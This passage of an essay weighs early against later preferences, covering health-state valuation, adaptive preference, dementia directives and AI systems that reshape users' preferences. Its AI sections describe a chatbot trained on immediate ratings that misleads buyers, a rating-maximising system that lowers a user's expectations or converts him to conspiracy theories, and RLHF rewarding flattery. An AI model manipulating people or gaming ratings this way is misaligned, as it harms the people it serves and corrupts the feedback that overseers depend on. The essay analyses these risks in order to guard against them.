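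They then tested two versions of a slightly newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, asked a chatbot about the products, and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 straight away, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. The regret rate reflects how many buyers then chose to return it.

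| Version of the chatbot | First rating | Later rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Trained on hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Nobody could have told from the first ratings alone which chatbot was misleading its customers. This result is striking, even though both models are small and now old. But it shows a difference between early and late preferences, not between preferences and well-being. Participants had the same goal throughout because the experimenters had assigned it, and they gave lower ratings the second time only because they had learned a fact. Informed preferences would have identified the better chatbot just as well as the second ratings did.

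### Whether hindsight judges correctly

The theorem assumes that evaluators correctly judge whatever they have seen, apart from random error. That is a safe assumption when someone judges a television against a stated requirement, but it fails for the people in the cold-water experiment, most of whom chose to repeat the more painful trial after experiencing both. More hindsight doesn't correct a bad memory the way it corrects a bad forecast. A person whose standards have changed may also approve of an outcome that they would once have had good reason to refuse.

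Hindsight also covers only the path someone took. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they would not have rated a chatbot lower for talking them out of a good purchase. If Tomas stays at home, he won't find out how he would have liked the residence, and a simulation could show this only by predicting exactly what Ana and the system don't know.

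## Whose valuation should count, that of people living with a condition or that of people imagining it?

Tomas can only imagine living in the residence. The residents know what it is like, but living there may have changed them. Health services face the same problem when they decide which treatments to pay for. To compare a drug for arthritis with a drug for depression, they need a number for how bad each condition is. Many countries get that number by asking the public to imagine having the condition. Sweden has traditionally preferred to ask people who have it.

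### A number for a state of health

Health economists value states of health on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. Multiplying a state's value by the years someone spends in it gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Four years at 0.75 make 3 QALYs, the same as three years in full health. A state that people consider worse than being dead has a negative value.

Patients usually describe their health on a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three levels for each, giving 243 possible states, and the newer one has five, giving 3,125. Researchers ask a sample of people to value some of these states and estimate the rest statistically. The result, called a value set, is used to convert any completed questionnaire into a number.

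One common way to value a health state is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living in the state for ten years and then dying, and offers a shorter life in full health instead. The respondent might accept nine healthy years but refuse three. The interviewer varies the number of healthy years until the respondent finds the two lives equally good. If that happens at six years, the state's value is 6/10, or 0.6.

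Krabbe (2013), in *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, points out that this works only if a state's value doesn't depend on how long it lasts. Constant nausea may be bearable for a week but not for ten years. Impatience also distorts the answers, because the years people give up come at the end. Suppose someone thinks a year in the state is worth 0.7 of a healthy year, but counts each year 5% less than the one before. She will accept about 6.4 healthy years in place of ten years in the state, so the researcher will record 0.64 instead of 0.7.

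### What the number decides

Suppose the public values a condition at 0.5 and patients who have it value it at 0.8. One drug cures the condition, and another extends patients' lives without improving it. Each costs £10,000 per year of benefit.

| | Public's value (0.5) | Patients' value (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one year of being cured | 0.5 QALYs | 0.2 QALYs |
| Cost per QALY of the cure | £20,000 | £50,000 |
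| Gain from one extra year with the condition | 0.5 QALYs | 0.8 QALYs |
| Cost per QALY of the extra life | £20,000 | £12,500 |

The two drugs cost the same per QALY under the public's valuation, but under the patients' valuation the cure costs four times as much per QALY as the drug that extends life. When patients rate their lives higher than the public does, using their ratings therefore weakens the case for curing them and strengthens the case for keeping them alive.

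Something similar is happening in England, although both the old and new values there come from the public. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses treatments for the National Health Service. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the pharmaceutical industry's trade body, reports that on 27 August 2026 NICE confirmed it would adopt a new value set for the five-level EQ-5D. Biz and colleagues (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, found that the switch raises the values of almost all states, especially severe ones. The QALYs gained from cancer treatments that extend life rose by 12.5% on average. For treatments outside cancer that improve life without extending it, the gain fell by 37.5%, which makes each QALY 60% more expensive if the price stays the same. NICE accepts that people with some chronic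 and disabling conditions could lose out, but considers the new values more accurate.

### Whose values, and values of what?

The debate is usually about whether to use patients' valuations or the public's. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, separate this question from whether people are valuing a state they are in or one they imagine.

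| | A state they imagine | Their own present state |
|---|---|---|
| **General public** | The value sets NICE uses | Swedish surveys in which people value their own health |
| **Patients** | People with one illness value descriptions of other states | People with arthritis value their own arthritis |

Most of the older studies compare the public's values for imagined states with patients' values for their own, so they change both who does the valuing and whether the state is imagined. The public also includes patients, so a large enough survey of the public will reach people with arthritis, who can value their own state without being recruited as patients.

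NICE's *Better data for better decisions* describes a value set as the judgements members of the public make about different health states, which reflect what society considers important. The new UK values are based on the preferences of 1,200 people, according to NICE's *Changes to cost effectiveness threshold* (2025).

Sweden's position has become less clear. TLV, the agency that decides which medicines the state subsidises, used to state a preference for values from people in the condition over values from people imagining it. Its new guidelines, *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), apply from 1 October 2026 and do not repeat that preference. They still require companies to start from what patients in the condition report about their quality of life. Patients may value their state directly, for instance in a time trade-off, or fill in a questionnaire.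 If they use a questionnaire, the company must name the value set it used, but TLV doesn't recommend one, so under this wording the values could come from the public. The practical change may be small, since *TLV update* (2026), by the consultancy Quantify Research, describes the guidelines as mostly consolidating existing practice.

In *Experience-Based Swedish TTO and VAS Value Sets for EQ-5D-5L Health States*, Burström, Teni and colleagues (2020) derived values for the five-level questionnaire from people who were in the states they valued, rather than from people imagining them.

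People living with a condition also have to use their imagination when they value it. In a time trade-off, someone who has had arthritis for twenty years must imagine full health, ten more years with her health unchanged, and dying. Brazier and colleagues therefore object to calling the result experience-based utility. She is choosing between imagined futures, so the result measures decision utility, though she knows one of the options well.

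Surveys of people's own health also reach few people who are very ill. In the main Swedish survey of 46,169 people, only about 46 (0.1%) were at the worst of three levels for mobility, and 95 of the 243 possible health states did not occur. Brazier and colleagues estimate that researchers would have to screen about a million people to find 200 in one of the rarer states on the five-level questionnaire. People in the worst health are also the least able to take part, like the residents who were too unwell to fill in Ana's survey.

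### Where the values differ

People with a physical condition usually value it more highly than people who imagine it, and the gap is largest when they value their own state. For mental illness the gap may run the other way. Brazier and colleagues describe a comparison of 3,376 patients across eight conditions with 2,997 members of the public. Anxiety and depression lowered the patients' values more than the public's, while pain and poor mobility lowered them less. In the Swedish and Chinese surveys of people's own health, anxiety and depression had the largest effect of the five dimensions, but pain had the largest effect in a German study and trouble with usual activities did in an American one.

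So adopting patients' values would probably make treatments for depression look like better value relative to treatments that help people walk, rather than simply making every condition look milder.

Part of the gap arises because the two groups are rating different things. A member of the public who reads that someone is blind may imagine going blind, which is the worst part, and forget the years that follow. Patients may also interpret the questions differently. One man with a spinal cord injury said he took a questionnaire's reference to walking to mean wheeling.

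Ana could make both of the public's mistakes about her father. She can easily picture him struggling up the stairs with his shopping, but she may think less about the evenings when he feels low.

### Knowledge, money and self-interest

*Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviews 82 articles and identifies 16 arguments for using patients' values and 19 for using the public's.

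The most common argument for using patients' valuations is that patients know what the condition is like. Members of the public have only a short description, dwell on what the patient has lost, and find it hard to tell severe states apart. For example, being able to speak makes an enormous difference to someone who is paralysed on one side, but to a healthy person the paralysis sounds terrible either way.

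Supporters of the public's values reply that illness distorts judgement too. Patients may no longer remember what full health allowed them to do, or may have changed what they mean by a given score. They may also find it harder than healthy people to tell *mild* states apart. Helgesson and colleagues point out that each side accuses the other of much the same errors. They conclude, tentatively, that patients' values are more accurate because patients are better informed, and that only evidence against this would change the balance. (One of them had earlier helped to produce a Swedish value set of this kind, as they disclose.)

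That conclusion seems too quick. A value of 0.6 compares a condition with full health, and knowing one of the two very well doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how they compare. The best judges may be people whose condition comes and goes, because they have recently been in both states, though they still have to remember one while in the other.

A second group of arguments concerns money. Taxpayers fund the health service, so perhaps their values should guide it. Helgesson and colleagues answer that this is about who should decide how to spend the money, not about how bad a condition is. A town can let its residents vote on whether to repair a bridge and still ask an engineer how much weight it will bear. A better version treats public health care as insurance, which people choose before they know what they will suffer from. This supports asking a well-informed public, because a sensible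 person choosing insurance would want to know what the illnesses are like.

Another worry is that patients will exaggerate to get treatment. Helgesson and colleagues reply that patients usually rate their condition higher than the public does, which weakens their claim to a cure. This answers only part of the worry, because a higher rating helps patients who want a drug that prolongs their lives, as the example of the two drugs shows.

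Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, held focus groups with 30 people in Sheffield. Most were surprised that decisions about health care relied on people imagining health states. One compared it to asking passers-by how a Porsche drives instead of asking its owner. Participants trusted patients' answers more, yet some were unwilling to change their own after seeing them. Thirty people from one city can't represent a country, and the researchers had just shown them data in which the public misjudged both physical and mental problems, which may have influenced their views. Still, if the public would rather rely on patients' valuations, it is harder to defend using the public's own on democratic grounds.

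### Informing the people who imagine

Brazier and colleagues favour a compromise in which members of the public value conditions after learning more about them. They describe a review of 14 studies that tried this with recordings, videos, simulated symptoms or exercises about adapting. In one study, people gave rheumatoid arthritis higher values after listening to patients explain how they had adapted to it. Discussion without such information seems to have less effect. When 15 people valued 41 health states repeatedly over six months, group discussion did not reliably change their values.

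It is hard to show that people's judgement has improved. Researchers mostly know only that the public's new values are closer to patients' values. This proves the public is better informed only if the patients were right to begin with. A moving film could shift values in the same way without improving judgement. Powell's participants wanted researchers to inform people without influencing them, but disagreed about where informing becomes influencing.

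Krabbe proposes having patients rank health states instead of scoring them, and he expects this to remove most of the effect of adaptation. Ranking should help if patients have only become more generous with their scores, because raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the order. It wouldn't help if illness had changed what they care about, because the order would then change too.

### Getting better at a life, or expecting less of it

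Whether adaptation is a distortion depends on what has changed. Irena, the resident who had a stroke, rated her life 7 before it, 4 a month afterwards and 7 again a year later. She may have become quick and confident with her walking frame, joined a choir because she can no longer dance, or found that she now cares more about her grandchildren than about going out. She may also have stopped hoping for much, or persuaded herself that she walks nearly as well as she used to.

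The philosopher Paul Menzel and his co-authors, whose classification many of the reviewed articles use, regard some of these changes as admirable and others as regrettable. If Irena has gained skills or found new activities, her days are better and her 7 is accurate. If she is wrong about how well she walks, part of her 7 comes from that mistake. The case is harder if she has lowered her expectations. She isn't wrong about any fact and may feel content, but a health service that relied on her rating would spend less on helping people like her to walk.

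Many disabled people report good lives. In 1999 the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger published interviews with 153 disabled people. Just over half of those with moderate or serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. The researchers called this the disability paradox because most outsiders expected such lives to be bad.

The psychologist Richard Lucas used surveys that had followed people in Germany and Britain for years, and reported in 2007 that life satisfaction fell when people became disabled and on average recovered little. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because someone whose satisfaction drops from 8 to 7 and stays there has lost something but still has a good life. Outsiders who imagine a drop to 3 are overestimating the loss.

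### The fox and the grapes

A content patient may still have lost something important. Two articles in the review use the example of a happy slave, who prefers slavery to freedom even though slavery harms the slave's real interests. Helgesson and colleagues argue that if a health state consists only of how it feels, people who aren't in it cannot correct the patient. But outsiders may notice a loss that the patient has stopped noticing if the state also includes what the person can do.

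Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has formed it by adjusting to limited options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, though he doesn't realise that this is the reason. He has learned nothing new about them, since he hasn't tasted them. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, which he thought a free person could do.

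The economist Amartya Sen warned that people who have been poor all their lives may learn to take pleasure in very little, and that a government that measured only their satisfaction would conclude that they needed nothing. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, just after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described Indian women who had put up with hunger or violent husbands without thinking they were entitled to anything better. She and Sen would judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be, as well as by how satisfied they are.

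Elizabeth Barnes argues in "Disability and Adaptive Preference" (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016) that disabled people's reports of contentment should not be dismissed as adaptive preferences. People also adjust to being short, being women and having children, and others usually believe them when they say they are content. Observers call a preference adaptive only when they already believe that the person's situation is bad. But whether disability is bad for people is the point in dispute, and disabled people's testimony is some of the best evidence about it, so using the label to dismiss that testimony assumes the conclusion. Barnes thinks this also does disabled people an injustice, since it treats them as unreliable witnesses to their own lives.

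Barnes's argument shows that a critic who doubts contented reports needs independent evidence. Sen had some, because hunger and illness can be measured without asking people how satisfied they are. When the contented person is deaf, the critic's evidence is often just that hearing people would hate to be deaf, and the research on imagined states gives good reason to distrust that. Nussbaum's list of central abilities includes moving freely from place to place, but a wheelchair user can do this in a city with ramps and lifts. Barnes's argument does not show that every contented report is sound, though. A disabled woman may be right that her life in a wheelchair is good and still be resigned to living in an institution that puts her to bed at seven.

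### Giving the option back

Elster suggested a way to tell learning from resignation. If someone prefers what they have because they learned about the alternatives, the preference should survive when those alternatives become available again, but if they were only making the best of it, they should change their mind. The fox who called the grapes sour would count as resigned if he ate them once somebody lowered the branch.

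Ana could apply it to her surveys. Most residents say they would not go back, but many of them have sold their homes. Suppose that of 100 residents, 70 have sold and 30 still own a home they could return to. If 63 of the 70 and 15 of the 30 say they would stay, that is 78% of all residents but only half of those with a real alternative. The comparison isn't perfect, because people who had doubts from the start may have kept their homes for that reason.

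The test fails in several situations. One common problem is that nobody can give the option back. A researcher can ask a paralysed man whether he would take a cure, but he has to answer about a life he is imagining. If he says no, he may be thinking of the work and friendships he has built around his present life. If he says yes, he may still have been right that his life was good, just as a happy tenant may accept a free house.

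Resignation can also last after the option returns. A man who has spent thirty years in an institution may refuse to leave because he no longer knows how to live anywhere else, and the test would misclassify his refusal as learning. The test could also mistake a change in taste for resignation when people's tastes change with their circumstances. Someone might enjoy the residence, go home, and enjoy home more within a month, without having been resigned in either place.

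It therefore helps to look at what else people want. A woman who says her life is good while campaigning for a lift at her local station still notices what she lacks. Several of the reviewed articles point out that patients with severe disabilities value small gains in mobility that healthy people hardly notice. People who had given up would probably care less about such gains.

Tomas's own preference could be adaptive too. He can no longer walk to the café, and that may be why he says he doesn't miss it. The system could suggest that someone drive him there every Thursday, which would restore that option without moving him. It could also arrange a month in the residence while Ana keeps his house ready for him. If he still chose home after that, Ana would find it harder to attribute his choice to ignorance or habit. But a month may cover only the hardest part of the move, before he has had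 time to adapt.

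## Which preferences count when they change over time?

Tomas might want something different after a month in the residence, a stroke, or a year of talking to a persuasive AI system. Whoever plans his care would then have to choose between what he wanted before and what he wants now. Philosophers and lawyers have debated this choice for decades in cases of dementia.

### Margo's directive

Margo was a real woman with Alzheimer's disease, and a medical student who met her thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. *Advance directives in dementia care* (Shelton and Geppert, 2024) retells her case, describing how she ate heartily and spent hours looking happily at the same magazines. In 1993 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to suppose that years earlier, while competent, she had signed an advance directive refusing any life-prolonging treatment if she developed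 dementia. If she then caught pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure, should her doctors give them to her?

Dworkin thought they should follow the directive. He had set out most of his reasons in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986):

1. People have a right to make decisions about their own lives, even decisions that are bad for them.
2. The point of this right is to let people shape their whole lives by their own values.
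3. Deciding how one will live and die with dementia is part of shaping a whole life.
4. Margo is still the person who signed the directive.
5. Only someone who can still see a decision in the context of a whole life can cancel it, and Margo no longer can.
6. So the directive stands, even though she is content.

An alternative to the second premise is that we respect people's decisions because they usually know best what is good for them. Dworkin objects that we also let people smoke even when they agree that they shouldn't, and let a patient refuse a treatment so that someone else can have it. This view would also weaken advance directives, since people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in.

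Dworkin supports the fifth premise with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he begs while competent, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident has temporarily deranged him and he would be appalled on recovering, Dworkin thinks they should refuse. The man would regret the transfusion in both cases, so predicted regret can't explain the difference. Dworkin explains it by arguing that only the competent man has changed his mind.

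This is a good argument, but it may matter that the deranged man, if given blood, will recover and have to live with what the doctors did, while Margo, if given antibiotics, will go back to her magazines and never be appalled. Dworkin answers in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that people have an interest in their lives going well as a whole, as well as in enjoying them. If Margo was right earlier about what would spoil her life, treating her harms her even though she never notices.

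### Dresser's reply

The law professor Rebecca Dresser argued in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy life and take part in it. Applied to Margo, the case for present experience goes like this:

1. A decision about treatment can affect only the patient's present and future.
2. Margo now enjoys her life and no longer cares about the values behind the directive.
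3. When she signed it, she had to guess what dementia would be like, and she can no longer correct the guess.
4. Antibiotics would let her go on enjoying her life, at little cost to her.
5. So her doctors should treat her.

In a later essay, *Dementia, Disability and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), Dresser asks doctors and families to work out how each option would affect the patient and to reject any that would be painful or distressing. Slides published by the National Academies support the third premise. They list negative stereotypes about dementia and a tendency to overestimate how much illness lowers well-being, a tendency also found in people who rate imagined states of health.

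The first premise is weaker than it looks, because doctors can affect whether Margo's past wishes come true even though they can't change her past. Similarly, a parent's wish for a distant child to thrive can come true without the parent ever knowing. But the parent still has that wish, whereas Margo lost hers through illness rather than by reconsidering it. Dworkin and Dresser disagree mainly about whether such a wish still counts. Dworkin's argument also depends on Margo remaining the same person, and he accepts that many of his conclusions would fail if dementia had replaced her with someone new.

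The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska's position, which lies between these two. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's may no longer care about her independence but still care deeply about her family, though she is too confused to work out how to act on it. Jaworska argues that the woman's ability to value things is enough to give her present interests authority, and that a surrogate should help her act on them. Margo's case then depends on whether she still values anything or only enjoys things, and her pleasure in the magazines doesn't show which.

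Tomas is competent, so Dworkin's argument supports what he wants now. Even if Tomas developed mild dementia, Dworkin would respect his choices as long as they were fairly stable and fitted the life he had led.

### How stable are treatment wishes?

Dworkin's argument protects Margo's directive only if she didn't change her mind while she was still competent. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their wishes or goals at least once.

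The count includes any change at all, and studies that asked more often found more of it. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each extra round of questions. Some of this may be noise. Suppose that a patient's preference never changes, but she gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 5% of the time. The chance that her answers will differ is about 10% if researchers ask her twice and about 30% if they ask seven times.

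Noise doesn't explain all the changes in patients' preferences, because the changes were also associated with patients' health, mood and understanding of their illness. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards preferring aggressive treatment. In another, patients who wanted to die at home were the least likely to change their minds.

Some wishes are also steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people, initially 82, for 24 weeks. Only 61% were consistent about how important it was to extend their lives, but 86% were consistent about how important it was to stay independent. Tomas's wish to live in his own home may be more like the wish for independence. The sample is small, though, and according to *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time*, most research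 of this kind covers white people in North America or Europe who live in the community.

These results weaken old directives even by Dworkin's test. If Margo signed hers ten years before she lost capacity and never looked at it again, she may have changed her mind in between without telling anyone. Preference predictors that learn from a patient's old messages have the same weakness. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) see a role for such tools, but in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* they cite research in which only 70% of patients' end-of-life preferences were stable. This gives doctors a reason to ask people again while they can still answer, but it doesn't show that Margo's present contentment should replace her directive.

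### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise. He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like a group of people who have to decide together, and scores each option by a weighted average of their utilities:

$$U(o) = w_{\text{past}}\,u_{\text{past}}(o) + w_{\text{present}}\,u_{\text{present}}(o) + w_{\text{future}}\,u_{\text{future}}(o)$$

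Here $o$ is an option, and the weights $w$ add up to 1. Giving Margo's earlier self all the weight leads to Dworkin's answer, and giving it none leads to Dresser's.

In this invented example, three versions of Tomas score the two ways of spending his remaining years out of 10.

| Version of Tomas | Home | Residence |
|---|---|---|
| Past, at 60 | 9 | 3 |
| Present, at 82 | 8 | 4 |
| Future, at 83 | 5 | 9 |

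The future scores come from two different men. The 5 is from Tomas after another year at home, and the 9 is from Tomas after a year in the residence. The weights then decide the choice:

| Weights (past, present, future) | Home | Residence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 6.3 | 6.9 |

Pettigrew leaves people much freedom in setting the weights, and simple rules for doing so have odd results. If every year of adult life counted equally, Tomas's more than 60 past years would outweigh the few he has left. If the weights fell steeply with distance from the present, the method would come close to just asking him what he wants now. The method also has to measure the three versions' preferences on a common scale, as the parliament of informed selves did.

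Pettigrew's method at least makes the disagreement explicit, but it becomes risky when someone else can influence the future self. The residence scores 9 partly because living there would change Tomas, so anyone who could make him a little more grateful could raise the score further and change the decision.

### When the system causes the change

AI researchers usually model a system's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, and the system takes an action. The action affects which state comes next, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change too. In their model, a person also has a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes anything that affects how they judge things, such as their tastes, beliefs and moods. Each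 $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. One rule gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of the person together:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ is the system's action at step $t$. The system's current action therefore affects how the person will score the system later.

Suppose an AI system orders Tomas's dinners and asks him to rate each one out of 10. He can be demanding or undemanding. The system can order a good dinner, or order a poor one and tell him he can't expect better at his age.

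| Tomas that evening | Good dinner | Poor dinner with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 6 | 2 |
| Undemanding | 8 | 8 |

He starts out demanding. The remark makes him undemanding the next evening, and a good dinner makes him demanding again. Over 30 evenings, good dinners earn the system 30 × 6 = 180 points. Poor dinners earn it 2 points on the first evening and 8 on each of the other 29, or 234 in total. The two strategies tie over three evenings, so a system that plans more than three evenings ahead scores higher by lowering his expectations.

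Neither version of Tomas would prefer this. The demanding Tomas would give the poor dinners only 60 points, and the undemanding Tomas would give either month 240. The system has scored higher by making him easier to please, and he eats worse as a result.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which the person changes permanently. If the change raises the long-run average rating the system can get, a system that maximises ratings as they come in will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Making the system short-sighted would protect Tomas's dinners, but it doesn't work in every case. Clickbait gets a high rating at once and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will use it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

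### Choosing a judge

In the dinner example, both versions of Tomas accept good dinners. The choice is harder when the versions disagree. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. As he is now, he scores being shown them at −100 and wants the system never to do it. Being shown them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100 and wants the system always to do it. If the system stops, he goes back to his old self.

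| Which preferences count | How they judge the system | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Bob as he was at the start judges every step | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, even if he later wants to stop |
| Current | Bob judges each step as he is at the time | The system converts him if it plans more than two steps ahead |
| Final | Bob as he is at the end judges everything | The system converts him even if it plans only one step ahead |
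| All, compared with inaction | Every version of Bob must find the system's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing | The system can't do anything |

Judging by final preferences gives the system the most freedom to manipulate. Instead of spending a month lowering Tomas's expectations about dinner, it could lower them with one remark on the last evening, and he would then look back and give all 30 dinners an 8.

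An AI system that serves a person's initial preferences gains nothing by getting the person to approve of its actions later, but it can still change the person while pursuing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him. If it does, he will find that he hates being a poet, and the assistant will keep encouraging him because his earlier self wanted it to.

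They examine four more standards:

- The system could follow the preferences that the person would have had without it. It would then give up on helping them to develop better ones, and it could still push the would-be poet into poetry.
- The system could maximise current ratings without altering how the person's preferences would have developed. In most of their examples, this leaves it only inaction.
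- Looking only one step ahead allows clickbait.
- Designers could pick one version of the person as the right one, such as an ideal adviser, but somebody has to justify the choice.

Carroll and colleagues see rough matches between these standards and existing methods. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the standard of current preferences. RLHF for language models resembles the standard of final preferences, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. On this interpretation, flattery can raise an answer's rating by improving the rater's mood before they judge it.

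The intuition that the conspiracy theorist's approval shouldn't count depends on the story attached to the numbers. Suppose instead that Bob hates the idea of physiotherapy and scores it at −100, but once he has started, he feels stronger and scores it at +100. The numbers are the same, but many people would now side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues argue that a different story can make the same influence look desirable, so the structure of the model may not be enough to identify the right standard. The model includes the change in Bob's preferences but not whether he learned something or was misled.

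### Limits on influence

Later work has tried to put that missing information back. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that a rule which always permits inaction would probably recommend it much of the time. They think that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, and that designers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. In their proposal, a system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

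- **Inner coherence:** it doesn't set the person's short-term wants, goals and deeper values against each other too much.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person, judging from their preferences at the end, doesn't reject what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** their preferences don't move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the person's factual mistakes don't grow.
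- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

Reflective endorsement alone would have the same weakness as final preferences, since a system can satisfy it by changing the person whose endorsement counts. The other limits are partly meant to prevent this. If the system told Tomas that everyone his age eats badly, it would be spreading a factual mistake. But it could also lower his expectations with true remarks chosen for their effect, and then perhaps only the limit on influence would stop it.

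Kanwal and Tran measure influence by adding up, over time, the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \leq B$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's way of acting, $\pi_0$ is the baseline, $d$ measures distance, and $B$ is the budget for total distance. A separate cap limits the distance at any one step. A lasting change adds to the sum at every step. With monthly steps and a budget of 12, a one-point change in what Tomas likes would use up the budget in a year, even if it came from making a friend. A five-point change that vanished after two months would use only 10, though the monthly cap might rule it out.

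Kanwal and Tran only sketch the proposal, leaving open the distance measure, the size of the budget and the baseline. They suggest that a tutoring system's baseline might be a human tutor, and they accept that comparing with no intervention is wrong for someone whose preferences are already changing in a harmful way, as in addiction. So designers still have to decide which changes are improvements. The advantage over a single reward function is that they have to decide this openly, so others can argue with it.

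### Approval after the move

Most people who moved to the residence say they would not go back. If they wanted to move in the first place, their earlier and later preferences agree, so their later approval is hardly needed to justify the move. But Tomas doesn't want to move, so if Ana defended moving him by saying that he would be glad afterwards, she would be relying on his later preferences alone.

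How strongly his approval would suggest that the move was good for him depends on how likely he would be to approve even if it had been a mistake. Suppose the system starts with a 50% probability that the move was good for a person, and 90% of people for whom it was good approve a year later. If only 30% of people for whom it was a mistake also approve, one person's approval raises the probability that the move was good for them to 75%. If 80% of them approve, because nearly everyone eventually accepts the move, the probability rises only to 53%.

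Later approval therefore supports a decision when the person might well have withheld it if things had gone badly. Approval from a resident who could have left, and who says she sleeps better because a nurse is on duty, is good evidence for the decision. But if a resident would have approved however life in the residence turned out, the decision itself produced her approval. She may approve because she has sold her house and sees no use in regret, or because the staff tell her every day how lucky she is. An AI system that scores well when residents are satisfied has an incentive to encourage this kind of approval. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) similarly warns economists that an AI system may become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create.

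People's tastes can change deeply without manipulation, as often happens when they become parents. One way to distinguish such changes from manufactured ones is to ask Tomas before he moves which changes in himself he would trust. He might say that Ana would have been right if he made friends in the residence and came to like it, but that she shouldn't take it as agreement if he simply stopped mentioning the house. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent such preferences about influence. Tomas could also be wrong about which changes to trust, but at least the move wouldn't have influenced his answer.

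Even genuine approval does not count as permission if it comes after the act. In Dworkin's example, doctors should respect the competent man's request for blood even if they know he will be appalled tomorrow. By the same reasoning, they should respect a competent refusal even if they know the patient will later be grateful. If Ana moved her father against his will and he thanked her a year later, she would have been right about how he would feel but would still have acted without his consent.

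Tomas's thanks might not even show that she had picked the better option, because people who stay at home may also be glad of it a year later. If he would later approve of whichever choice they made, his approval gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

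## What should the system do when preferences, advice and experience disagree?

Whatever philosophers conclude, Ana's system has to book something for Tomas or leave him where he is. Its designers could give it one of five policies:

1. Follow the preference that the affected person states now.
2. Tell the affected person any facts that might change their choice, ask again, and follow the answer, whatever it is.
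3. Estimate what a fully informed version of the person, who makes no errors of reasoning, would want the actual person to do, and do that.
4. Choose the option under which the rest of the person's life will feel best in total.
5. Do what the norms of the system's role require, such as the norms of a good assistant.

Tomas may be wrong about the residence, so his case doesn't show how a policy treats someone who has the facts right and still makes a harmful choice. Josef, who is also invented, is 74 and keeps bees. He has had one severe allergic reaction, and his doctor puts the chance of a fatal sting at 5% a year. Josef understands the risk, carries adrenaline, and asks the system to order two more hives.

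### Taking people at their word

If the system follows present preferences, Tomas stays at home and Josef gets his hives. The best defence of this policy is that each man has to live with the result, and neither has asked anyone to improve his aims. Compliance is also easy to check, since anyone can compare what Tomas asked for with what the system did. But under the same policy, the system would give the thirsty person the poisoned glass. If Tomas wants to stay at home only because he thinks residents can't cook, he could miss a place he would like because nobody phoned to ask.

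Informing people and asking again corrects such mistakes and still leaves the decision with them. Tomas hears about the kitchens, has lunch at the residence, and then chooses. Josef may not realize that a 5% risk every year adds up to a 40% risk over ten years. If he still wants the hives after hearing this, the system orders them.

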